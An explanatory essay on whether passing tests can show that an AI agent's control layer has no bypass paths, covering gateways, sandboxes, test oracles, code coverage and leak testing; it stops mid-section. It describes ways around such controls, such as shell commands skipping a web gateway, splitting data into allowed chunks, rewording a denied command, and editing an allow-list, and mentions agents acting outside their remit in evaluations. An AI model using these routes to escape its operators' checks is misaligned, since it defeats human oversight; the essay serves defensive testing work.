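# What passing test suites can and cannot show about AI control mechanisms

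## What does it mean to say that an AI control layer cannot be bypassed?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a command line. The model produces only text. To get a file, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software either fetches the file or rejects the request. An AI control layer is software that sits between an AI system and the outside world in this way and allows or blocks each action the system attempts.

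Developers use control layers to stop agents from deleting data, leaking secrets or contacting people they shouldn't. Before relying on a control layer, developers usually test it on prepared cases for which they know the right outcome. If it passes every case, they may claim that it has no bypass paths, meaning that nothing the agent does can get around it. This claim is broader than it looks, and it must be stated exactly before anyone can judge how well a set of tests supports it. The question is pressing because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside their remit during evaluations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

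### Gates, routes and sinks

A control layer usually has several parts. A tool gateway is a program that receives the agent's tool requests and passes on the ones it accepts. A permission check compares a request with written rules. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent's programs can reach only the files and devices the operator chose. A network filter blocks traffic from the machine to addresses outside a permitted set.

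Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks permissions against deny, ask and allow rules, in that order. The first matching rule applies, so a broad deny rule always overrides a narrow allow rule. Anthropic stresses in its manual that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, likewise cautions in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

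A sink is a place where an action takes effect, such as the disk or the network. A route is a way for an action to travel from the AI system to a sink, and a gate is a point where the control layer checks the action. A sink often has several routes with different gates. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), a University of Vermont guide for its computer users, describes two routes from Claude Code to the files on a person's machine. One runs through the built-in tools for reading and editing files, and permission rules govern those tools. The other runs through the command line and every program that a command starts. Permission rules decide whether a command may start, and then a sandbox enforced by the core of the operating system limits what the command can touch. The sandbox does not restrict the built-in reading tool, and the guide says the most common mistake is to assume that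 it restricts everything the agent reads.

### A gateway with a three-part rule

A small invented example will serve from here on. An agent has a web tool, and every request from that tool goes to a gateway. The gateway looks at three conditions:

- A: a person approved the request.
- B: the host, meaning the computer at the other end, is on a list.
- C: the size of the request is at most 1,000 bytes.

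The gateway allows the request if A or (B and C) holds, so human approval is enough by itself. Without approval, the host must be on the list and the request must be small. Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. The gateway should allow five of them, the four in which A is true and the one in which only B and C are true, and refuse the other three.

The agent also has a shell tool that runs typed commands, some of which can make web requests without going through the gateway. The network is therefore a sink with two routes to it, and the three-part rule applies only to the route through the gateway.

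Anthropic warns Claude Code users that restricting the web-fetching tool does not by itself prevent network access, because an agent with permission to use the shell can still reach any address with standard command-line programs.

### The claim in full

A bypass path is any way for a forbidden action to reach a sink. To claim that a control layer has none is to make a universal statement: for every route and every input, no forbidden action reaches a sink. Let R be the set of all routes from the agent to any sink, and X the set of all inputs. Write F(x) when the rules forbid the action that input x would bring about, and E(r, x) when that action takes effect after the agent sends x along route r. The claim is then:

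for all r in R and all x in X, if F(x) then not E(r, x).

A single pair of r and x for which F(x) and E(r, x) both hold makes the claim false.

In this statement, R contains every route that exists, including any missing from the designers' inventory of routes and sinks. X has to cover both the content of a request and the circumstances in which it arrives, such as which approvals are on file and whether the system is restarting. F depends only on x, so if the rules forbid sending 5,000 unapproved bytes to an unlisted host, they forbid it through the shell as well as through the gateway. If the three-part rule is read as applying only to the gateway's own traffic, it becomes a narrower claim that could be true even while the agent sends data from the shell without restriction.

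Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They observed that it is hard to prove a system meets such a requirement, because one must show that it counters every possible threat. They added that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the whole system. This warning would apply to the agent with a shell even if the gateway were flawless.

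The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because it takes the rules as given. Irvine (1999), in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, explains that access control theory covers only whether a system enforces a policy, not whether the policy is appropriate. An agent that sends a 50,000-byte file to a listed host in fifty requests of 1,000 bytes each has not bypassed the control layer, because every request satisfies B and C. Irvine notes a related problem in databases, where a person can infer protected facts from queries that are each legitimate, and she places it outside the framework. A control layer that refuses everything on every route also has no bypass paths, even though it is useless.

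### Where the idea comes from

The requirement that every action be checked predates AI agents by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel convened by the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel had to assume a hostile user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. It believed existing systems could not cope with such a user because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built the controls to contain accidents.

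The usual way of examining a system's security at the time was to set a "tiger team" on it, a group of experts who tried to break in. Anderson thought the value of this questionable. The results depended heavily on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws that a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever failed to break in, one could say only that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed so far.)

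The panel proposed a design called the reference monitor instead of testing security by trying to break in. In this design, a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

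The last requirement matters because, Anderson argued, there is no basis for certifying a system as secure if nobody can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases. The requirements also constrain one another, as his discussion of a contemporary Honeywell computer shows. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the last requirement, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis.

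Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder gave the "always invoked" requirement the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured protection as a wall around the object, with a guard at its door. The guard corresponds to the gate in a control layer. Complete mediation is mainly about whether the wall has other openings, while most discussion of a permission rule is about how well the guard checks requests.

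They also applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of the common shortcut of reusing the result of an earlier check instead of repeating it. If someone's authority has changed since the check, the saved result is out of date. In the gateway, an approval that a person gave in the morning and withdrew at noon should not let a request through in the afternoon.

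The reference monitor seems to have survived as an ideal that few organisations have to meet. According to Irvine, a 1997 security symposium held a debate on whether it still suited modern systems, and its defenders won by a large margin. The US government's catalogue of security controls repeats the three requirements almost word for word, in the entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. But none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that entry, not even the one for high-impact systems.

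### Absent, switched off or wrong

Each of Anderson's requirements rules out a different way of bypassing a control mechanism. Irvine explains that a program can go around the mechanism if some accesses do not invoke it, that the checks may never run if an attacker can alter it, and that a flawed mechanism does not enforce the policy.

In the example, the check is absent for the shell, because a web request from it passes through no gate that applies the three-part rule or any other rule. Such a path is called an unmediated route, and it can exist without any malfunction. Even if the gateway's code is perfect, studying that code will not reveal the shell.

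A check that is switched off is still part of the design but does not stop the action. Sometimes the operator switches it off. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic tells users to reserve this mode for isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage, and administrators can disable it for everyone they manage. Anderson dealt with deliberate suspension under "always invoked" rather than under tampering. He held that if some programs run with the check suspended, those programs are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the rest of it. This section groups suspension with tampering because in both cases an existing check fails to stop the action. Tampering also includes changes that leave the check running. If the agent can edit the file that lists the hosts, condition B still runs on every request but no longer protects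 anything.

Protecting a check from tampering tends to require further checks. Saltzer and Schroeder give the simple example of a machine that confines each program to one region of memory. A special register holds the region's limits, so programs must not be able to load that register freely. The hardware therefore permits loading only when a certain bit is on. That bit also needs protection, so a further mechanism ensures that an ordinary program can turn it on only by handing control to the supervisor, the trusted program that manages the machine, at a planned entry point. The chain of checks ends with the supervisor, so the whole arrangement fails if the supervisor works incorrectly.

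A wrong check runs on the right route but gives the wrong answer. If a programmer wrote the gateway's rule as "A or B", leaving out the size limit, the gateway would let unapproved requests of any size go to listed hosts. Real errors can be subtler, because a check often examines a description of an action rather than the action itself. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which upload code to a shared store. The same upload with an extra option between the two words does not match the rule. The manual therefore describes such a rule as covering the form the model usually produces, and warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program".

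A control layer can make a wrong decision without creating a bypass path. If a gateway wrongly refuses a small, unapproved request to a listed host, nothing forbidden reaches the network. People also tend to notice this kind of error sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse by default and grant access only on stated conditions, because a mistake in such a system tends to produce a refusal, and a refused user complains. People doing ordinary work seldom attempt what the rules forbid, so a mistake that lets too much through may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

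### Tests, oracles and passes

Testing is one way to look for a bypass. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares what happens with what should happen. The oracle is whatever determines whether the outcome is right. It may be an expected answer that the programmer wrote beforehand, a second program that computes the answer independently, or a person who inspects the result. A test passes when its oracle accepts the outcome. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it passes when every test in it does.

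Suppose a test sends the gateway an unapproved request of 500 bytes for a host that is not on the list. Then A and B are false, C is true, and the right outcome is a refusal. One possible oracle accepts the outcome if the gateway replies "refused". A stricter one monitors the network and accepts the outcome only if no traffic leaves for that host. The two would give different results for a gateway that reported a refusal but forwarded the request anyway. Only the stricter oracle observes the sink, where the claim about bypass paths applies. With either oracle, the test fixes r as the route through the gateway and x as that one request.

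## What follows when every test passes?

If a forbidden action takes effect in even one test, the control layer has a bypass path, no matter how many other tests pass. This assumes that the oracle was right to count the action as forbidden. If the control layer stops the action, the test shows that it works for that route and input, but not whether it works in any other case.

Ten thousand passes confirm ten thousand cases. To conclude anything about the rest, testers need a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, describes this as the central problem of the subject. Testers have finitely many results but want a conclusion about all possible inputs, and there may be infinitely many, so they must assume something about the program.

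### Counting the inputs

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users still needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

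Dijkstra had in mind a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working paper, he concluded from this that a demonstration of correctness should rest on the program's text alone, as a formal proof does.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because some code has few enough inputs to test them all. Suppose the gateway's programmer put the three-part rule in its own function. The function takes three true-or-false values, A (approved), B (listed host) and C (small enough), and returns "allow" or "refuse". Eight tests cover every input. If all eight pass, the function is correct, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The tester needs all eight, because the faulty rule "A or B" would fail only one of them, the one where an unapproved request goes to a listed host but is too large.

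But the agent sends the gateway a request, not three true-or-false values, and other code has to work out from the request whether A, B and C are true. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible host names of exactly twenty lower-case letters, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 600 billion years. The circumstances of a request multiply the cases further. Even if only four kinds of event matter (an approval, a withdrawal of approval, a request and a restart), there are about 10¹⁸ different sequences of thirty events.

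The size check is easier. A tester could try every size from 0 to 10,000 bytes in 10,001 tests and then make a claim about that range only, which would not cover a request of 10,001 bytes. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* suggests narrowing a claim in this way, with the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today.

### What a sufficient set of tests would need

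Since nobody can run every test, it would help to know when a smaller set is enough. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors after all. They looked at selection criteria. A criterion is a rule that says which sets of tests are acceptable, such as "at least one request for each of the eight combinations". They gave two conditions for a criterion, relative to the program under test:

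- It is reliable if all the sets it accepts agree, so that either every one of them passes or every one of them fails.
- It is valid if, whenever the program mishandles some input, at least one of the sets it accepts fails.

If a criterion meets both conditions, a single passing test set proves the program correct. Suppose such a set passed but the program had an error. Validity implies that some acceptable set would fail, and reliability implies that all acceptable sets would then fail, including the one that passed, which is a contradiction.

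Passing tests prove little if the criterion for choosing them is only reliable or only valid. Take the gateway with the faulty rule "A or B". The criterion "any ten requests of at most 1,000 bytes" is reliable for this gateway, because every such set passes. It isn't valid, because the fault affects only larger requests. The criterion "any ten requests" is valid, because some sets of ten include a large, unapproved request to a listed host, but it isn't reliable, because other sets don't. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports a later finding that every criterion meets at least one of the two conditions for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that no acceptable set exposes, so all the acceptable sets pass, which makes the criterion reliable.

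The theorem is correct but hard to use, because a tester must first show that the criterion meets both conditions, and passing tests don't show that. Bougé therefore treats testing as a special kind of proof, in which someone has to argue that the criterion is good enough before running the tests can establish anything.

In practice the argument is often an assumption of uniformity. The tester sorts the inputs into groups and assumes that the program handles either all members of a group correctly or none of them, so one test per group is enough. This assumption can fail for the eight combinations of A, B and C, even though they look like natural groups. Suppose the gateway compares only the beginning of a host name with its list. It would then treat "files.example.other.net" as the listed host "files.example". It would still refuse most small, unapproved requests to unlisted hosts but let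 a few through, so one test from that group would probably pass.

In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) used "reliable" a little differently, for a set of test data that reveals an error whenever the program has one. He proved that no computer procedure for choosing tests can produce a reliable set for every program.

Such a test set exists for every program. For a faulty program, one input that triggers the fault is enough, and for a correct program any set will do. The difficulty is finding such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct. If a procedure could always find one, a computer could generate the tests, run them, and so decide whether any program meets its specification, which no algorithm can do in general. Howden's result does not rule out methods that work on restricted kinds of program, as the eight tests do for the decision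 function. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then largely gave up the search for ideal criteria and turned to practical approximations, such as measuring how much of a program's code the tests execute.

### How a fault gets past a test

A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. It exposes the fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault puts the program into a wrong internal state, that error spreads to something visible from outside, and the oracle detects it.

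*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates this chain with a program that manages subscriptions. A test charges a monthly fee of 10 to an account that holds 10. The program should cancel a membership only if the balance falls below zero, but a fault makes it cancel at zero as well, so the customer pays and immediately loses the membership. The test still passes because it checks only that the charge went through and that the balance is now zero, not whether the membership is still active.

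The gateway could have a similar fault. Suppose some requests arrive in several pieces, and a separate part of the program adds up the sizes of the pieces before the gateway checks condition C, but mistakenly includes only the first two. If every request in the test suite comes in one piece, no test reaches the fault. A request in two pieces reaches it, but the total is still right. With three pieces of 200 bytes each, the total is wrong, 400 instead of 600, but both numbers are below the limit, so C is true either way and the error has no further effect.

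With three pieces of 400 bytes, the gateway records 800 bytes for a request of 1,200, so C is wrong. The gateway still makes the right decision if a person approved the request, or if nobody approved it and the host is not on the list. The wrong total can change the decision only when an unapproved request goes to a listed host. A test suite could contain hundreds of requests and still lack one that is in three or more pieces, unapproved, addressed to a listed host and of a size at which the error changes the decision. The mutation analysis in a later section measures how often faults go undetected in this way.

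Even if the suite contains such a request and the gateway wrongly allows it, the test fails only if the oracle detects the error. An oracle that only checks whether the gateway replied within a second won't detect it. Neither will one that works out the right answer from the gateway's own record of the size. The recorded size is 800 bytes, so the oracle's expected result is "allow", which matches what the gateway did.

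Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found tests with this defect in an air traffic control simulator. One checked the width of the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits, with a tolerance of 6%. A deliberate fault in a table of speeds made the loop 24% too narrow, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, at the same wrong speed. Canedo points out that more inputs cannot help in such a case, because the fault changes the measured and expected values together. For the gateway, the remedy is to take the size from somewhere else, such as the tester's own count of the bytes sent.

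For the agent's shell tool, the chain fails at its first step. The tool's web requests bypass the gateway, so no test that sends requests to the gateway can reach the missing check, whatever oracle the test uses.

### Passes with nothing behind them

In logic, the statement "every test in the suite passed" is true even if the suite contains no tests. Software can likewise report a pass when no tests have run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a program that decided whether a new version of monitoring software could be released. The monitoring software looked for certain conditions in stored sensor readings. On one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although one part of it had run neither of its two checks for false alarms and another had run only six of its eight consistency checks.

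The cause was a database that nobody had initialised in the test environment. Every check that needed it produced an error, which the software recorded as "unavailable". The release gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result. With no results, it counted zero violations, which qualified as a pass. A second rule failed the run only if the combined result was explicitly "false", so "no answer" also counted as a pass. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign was the short running time, which looked like good performance.

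Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does. The release gate now also compares the number of checks it ran with the number expected. It takes the expected number from the check definitions, so that number rises when someone adds a check. The next run failed because only six of the eight checks had run, the same six that had been enough to pass for a fortnight. Jeon also recommends testing any rule of this kind with an input on which nothing runs, because inputs that produce results will never expose the problem. The system is anonymous, so readers can't inspect it, but the failure follows from the decision rules alone, and anyone can look for such rules in their own software.

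Counting the checks did not make them good. Separate work on the same system found a detector that met its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If the detector had stopped working altogether, the repaired release gate would still have reported a pass.

A test of a control layer can fail to show whether the layer works, even if every planned run takes place. Suppose testers give an agent a hundred tasks and no forbidden action takes effect. If the agent never attempted one, then F(x) was false every time, and the statement "if F(x) then not E(r, x)" would have been true even without the gate.

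A tester chooses the input to ordinary software, but an agent given a task decides which requests to make, so the situation the test is meant to cover may never arise. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *SSCBench* when they gave agents false information, such as a message saying that a flight booking had been changed when it had not. They wanted to identify cases where an agent relied on the falsehood despite having seen evidence against it. In 44 runs the agent relied on the falsehood and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of them. The other 27 runs cannot show that an agent disregarded evidence it already had.

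A report of zero violations should therefore include the number of attempts. Jeon applies the same caution to a count of zero refusals, which could mean that the gate checked every request and found nothing to refuse, that no possible request could trigger a refusal, or that the check never ran. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) gives both figures. In its simulated town of AI agents, a strict rule held crimes to zero over 18 runs while refusing 341 attempts. This is evidence that the rule worked against the attempts the agents made. Those attempts were probably less varied than the number suggests, since the paper lists among its limitations a single dominant offender whose prompt encouraged offending. It also says that the agents had no means of attacking the enforcement mechanism, so the result doesn't show whether the mechanism would resist tampering.

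Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies. When no attack succeeded in a banking test, they verified that the agent had attempted the attacks. In an airline customer service test, 234 of the 353 calls that changed something broke the policy without the gate, compared with 3 of 116 with it. Calls that broke no rule fell only from 119 to 113, so the agent seems to have done about as much legitimate work with the gate, rather than merely becoming less active.

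Even when a test records a refusal, the gate may not have caused it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the refusals of a filter placed in front of a language model from those of the model. In one set of conditions, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44. Under the usual way of reporting results, all of these would be credited to the filter. The total could change with a different model behind the same filter. A tester can isolate a gate by sending it forbidden requests directly from a script, with no model involved. Any refusal then comes from the gate, but the script contains only the requests its author thought of.

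### Why leaks are harder to test for

Operators often also want assurance that no secret information leaves the system. This claim differs in logical form from the claim about bypass paths. One run is enough to see whether a forbidden action took effect, but a leak may consist entirely of actions the rules allow.

Suppose the agent reads a file containing a secret, which is either "yes" or "no", and then sends a 300-byte request to one of two listed hosts. The gateway rightly allows the request. Whether the request reveals the secret depends on what the agent would have done if the secret had been the other answer. Someone watching the network learns the secret if the agent would have picked the other host, but learns nothing if it would have sent the same request to the same host.

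Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, built this comparison into a definition called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For a system that involves no chance, the claim that it leaks nothing can take this form:

for all runs s and t, if s and t have the same public inputs, then an observer sees the same thing in both.

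The secrets in s and t may differ, and the observer sees the timing and size of requests as well as their content. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) generalised the point in *Hyperproperties*. Some requirements hold whenever each run of a system is acceptable by itself. Others, such as noninterference, concern the whole set of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider called these hyperproperties.

A test that looks at one run at a time cannot establish whether an agent leaks the secret. An agent that ignores the secret and tosses a coin to choose between the two hosts leaks nothing, so a fair test must accept all four combinations of secret and host. A second agent that picks the first host for "yes" and the second for "no" reveals the secret every time. But both of its possible runs are among those four, so the test accepts this agent too.

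Testers have to compare runs instead, keeping everything the same except the secret. If the system is deterministic, one pair of runs that the observer can tell apart refutes the claim, and a pair that look the same confirms it only for that pair. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a single difference may be due to chance. The coin-tossing agent, for example, will pick different hosts in about half the pairs. Testers therefore have to repeat the task many times with each secret and compare how often each outcome occurs.

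## Does high code coverage make a pass more convincing?

Testers can't run every input, but they can measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests executed. Developers often report it alongside a pass, for instance "all tests passed, with 95% coverage". Coverage matters because a test suite can't find a fault in a part of the control layer that it never runs. Software researchers have long disagreed about whether high coverage is evidence that there are no faults.

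### Three ways to measure coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run at least once. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, is the share of branches that the tests take, where a branch is either of the two ways a program can continue at a decision point.

A decision may combine several conditions, such as A (approved), B (listed host) and C (small enough) in the gateway's rule. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the suite to show that each condition can change the decision by itself, using two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Aviation standards require MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. All three measures work only if someone has written the rule out as code, which isn't the case for a gate that relies on a neural network.

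Suppose the gateway's decision function has three statements. One checks whether "A or (B and C)" holds, one allows the request if it does, and one refuses the request if it doesn't. A test in which A, B and C are all true runs the first two statements and takes one of the two branches, so statement coverage is 67% and decision coverage is 50%. A second test, in which A and B are false and C is true, runs the remaining statement and takes the other branch, which brings both measures to 100%.

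Yet neither test runs the size check. Most programming languages evaluate conditions from left to right and stop as soon as the result is settled, which is called short-circuit evaluation. In the first test, A is true, so the gateway doesn't evaluate the remaining conditions. In the second, A and B are both false, so the request fails whatever its size. If the programmer had set the limit at a million bytes, or if the size check crashed the gateway whenever it ran, both tests would still pass with full statement and decision coverage.

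MC/DC closes this gap with four tests. Each test's name in the table gives the values of A, B and C in order, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Approved (A) | Listed host (B) | Small enough (C) | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | no | yes | yes | allow |
| FFT | no | no | yes | refuse |
| FTF | no | yes | no | refuse |
| TFT | yes | no | yes | allow |

FFT and TFT differ only in A, FTT and FFT only in B, and FTT and FTF only in C. In each pair the gateway should allow one request and refuse the other. A gateway with the faulty rule "A or B", which ignores size, would fail FTF.

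The saving grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can usually manage with eleven tests.

The four MC/DC tests leave four of the eight combinations untested. A programmer could build 256 logically different rules from three true-or-false conditions. Of these, 64 would pass the two tests that gave full decision coverage, 16 would pass the four MC/DC tests, and only the correct rule would pass tests of all eight combinations. One of the 16 is "A or (B equals C)", which a programmer might write by using the wrong operator. This rule allows a request when B and C are both false, so the gateway would let an unapproved request of any size above the limit go to any unlisted host.

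### A check that nobody wrote

Coverage tools measure only the code that exists, so a missing check doesn't lower the score. Even full MC/DC can miss such a fault, as the faulty rule "A or B" shows. The four tests above expose the fault, but they come from the correct rule. A tester who works from the faulty code sees a decision with only two conditions, and three tests are enough for full MC/DC: neither condition true, only A true, and only B true. If all three requests happen to be small, the gateway decides each of them correctly. Every test then passes with 100% on every coverage measure, even though the code never checks the size of a request.

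The agent's shell tool is a larger example of the same problem. Its web requests never enter the gateway, so a coverage report on the gateway has no line for them. Measuring the shell tool's own code wouldn't help much, because the report would show that the statement that sends a request had run, but not that a check should have come before it. The percentage also depends on which files the coverage tool is set to measure. If a control layer includes a network filter whose code is left out of the measurement, the total can reach 100% without a single test of the filter.

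### A line that ran five million times

Coverage records that a line ran, but not the values it ran with, so a covered line can still contain an undetected fault. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated testing tools had hit the vulnerable line five million times without catching the problem.

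*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the fault. In one common video format, each frame consists of one or more numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the value 65,535 to mark blocks that have not been assigned to a slice. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so no slice normally gets that number. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, counting from zero, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an unassigned position beyond the picture's edge as part of that slice, writes outside its allocated memory, and crashes.

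A coverage measurement would have shown that the line had run, but it would not have distinguished the five million harmless executions from one that triggered the vulnerability. By 2014, Google had spent two years testing FFmpeg with automatically generated inputs, on as many as 2,000 processor cores, and had added sample files to raise code coverage (Google, 2014). The vulnerability dates from 2010, so it was present throughout. It was not especially dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could easily use it to do more than cause a crash.

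The gateway could have a similar fault. Suppose it stores the size of a request as a 16-bit number, which restarts from zero after 65,535. It would record a request of 66,036 bytes as 500 bytes, and C would be true. The four MC/DC tests would pass if their small requests had 500 bytes and their large one 5,000. In those tests, the size check would have returned both true and false, and each result would have changed a decision, but an agent could still send very large unapproved requests to a listed host.

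Coverage also doesn't depend on the oracle. Deleting every expected answer from a test suite and keeping only the inputs would leave coverage unchanged, because the same lines would still run. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives a small example. A program keeps a running total that starts at zero, and the only test adds 6 and then checks that the total is even. The test covers every statement and branch, but it would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to write the addition, because zero is also even.

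Code is pseudo-tested if tests run it but none of them fails when someone removes its contents. One study looked for such code in 14 Java projects by emptying one method (a named block of code) at a time and rerunning the tests that used it. The researchers judged the amount of pseudo-tested code acceptable where the tests examined small units separately, but not where each test ran a large part of the system and checked only the end result. Many tests of control layers also check only the end result. When an agent works through a whole task and the tester checks only whether anything forbidden happened, much of the gate's code runs without anyone checking what it did.

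### Do suites with more coverage find more faults?

The examples so far show that a fault can survive full coverage, but not how often this happens. Coverage could still be a good guide if suites with higher coverage usually found more faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) cast doubt on the idea that high coverage makes a pass more convincing in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests for five Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with one small deliberate fault) that it detected.

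Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage and fault detection were less strongly correlated when they compared suites with the same number of tests. When they ignored suite size, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two measures rank the suites identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. But a suite with more tests tends both to cover more code and to detect more mutants, which could produce this correlation even if coverage itself contributed nothing. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for a library that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for one that handles Microsoft documents, depending on suite size and the type of coverage. Stricter coverage measures predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage.

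They concluded that high coverage does not indicate an effective suite. They also cautioned that their suites rarely reached very high coverage, the only range where some earlier studies had found a benefit. This matters for control layers because a developer who cites coverage for one will probably cite a figure near 100%, where this experiment provides little evidence.

Other studies have found stronger links. *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness* (Kochhar, Thung and Lo, 2015) used real bugs instead of mutants. It found a moderate correlation between coverage and the bugs that a suite caught for one large system, HTTPClient, and a strong correlation for another, Rhino. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) analysed 16,000 bug reports and fixes from SAP HANA, a large industrial software project, and found significantly fewer later bugs in covered code than in uncovered code.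 This is useful evidence from real development, but the tests may not have caused the difference, because teams that test their code thoroughly may also write it more carefully.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) try to resolve the conflict. They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers write a test to exercise something the existing tests miss, not to reach a certain number of tests, so size and coverage rise together. Holding one fixed necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other.

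They also found a statistical problem in studies that ask whether random suites detect one particular real fault. One fault in their data had 6,068 available tests, of which 23 could detect it. A random tenth of those tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so nearly all suites of that size succeed. With so few failures to explain, no measure of suite quality can correlate strongly with success. If p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and the quality scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

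r = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point z that has a share p of the curve above it. The limit is about 0.8 when half the suites succeed and 0.58 when nine in ten do. A researcher who expects a perfect relationship to score 1 would wrongly call it moderate. This limit doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants detected rather than success on a single fault, but the objection about size does.

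Chen and colleagues then compared two kinds of test suite on 231 real faults. They built the first kind by picking tests in random order and keeping only those that raised coverage. The second kind was purely random and the same size. On average, the suites built for coverage were more likely to detect the fault, so coverage does help in deciding which test to add next.

Coverage was a poorer guide to which tests a suite could do without. Chen and colleagues took suites that detected a fault and removed tests while keeping full coverage. The smaller suites were much less able to detect the fault, because the discarded tests were often the ones that had caught it. Two suites with identical coverage can therefore differ greatly in which faults they detect. For a control layer, this suggests that working to raise coverage is worthwhile, but that someone who sees only the final percentage doesn't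 learn much about the suite.

### When a model writes the tests from the code

Most of this research concerns tests that people wrote, but language models now write many tests, usually by reading the code being tested. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined this practice in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They used 318 methods from 17 Java projects. For each method, they had a version with a real bug and the version the developers had repaired.

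They gave both versions to 11 language models. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. Each setting produced one suite for each version of each method, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

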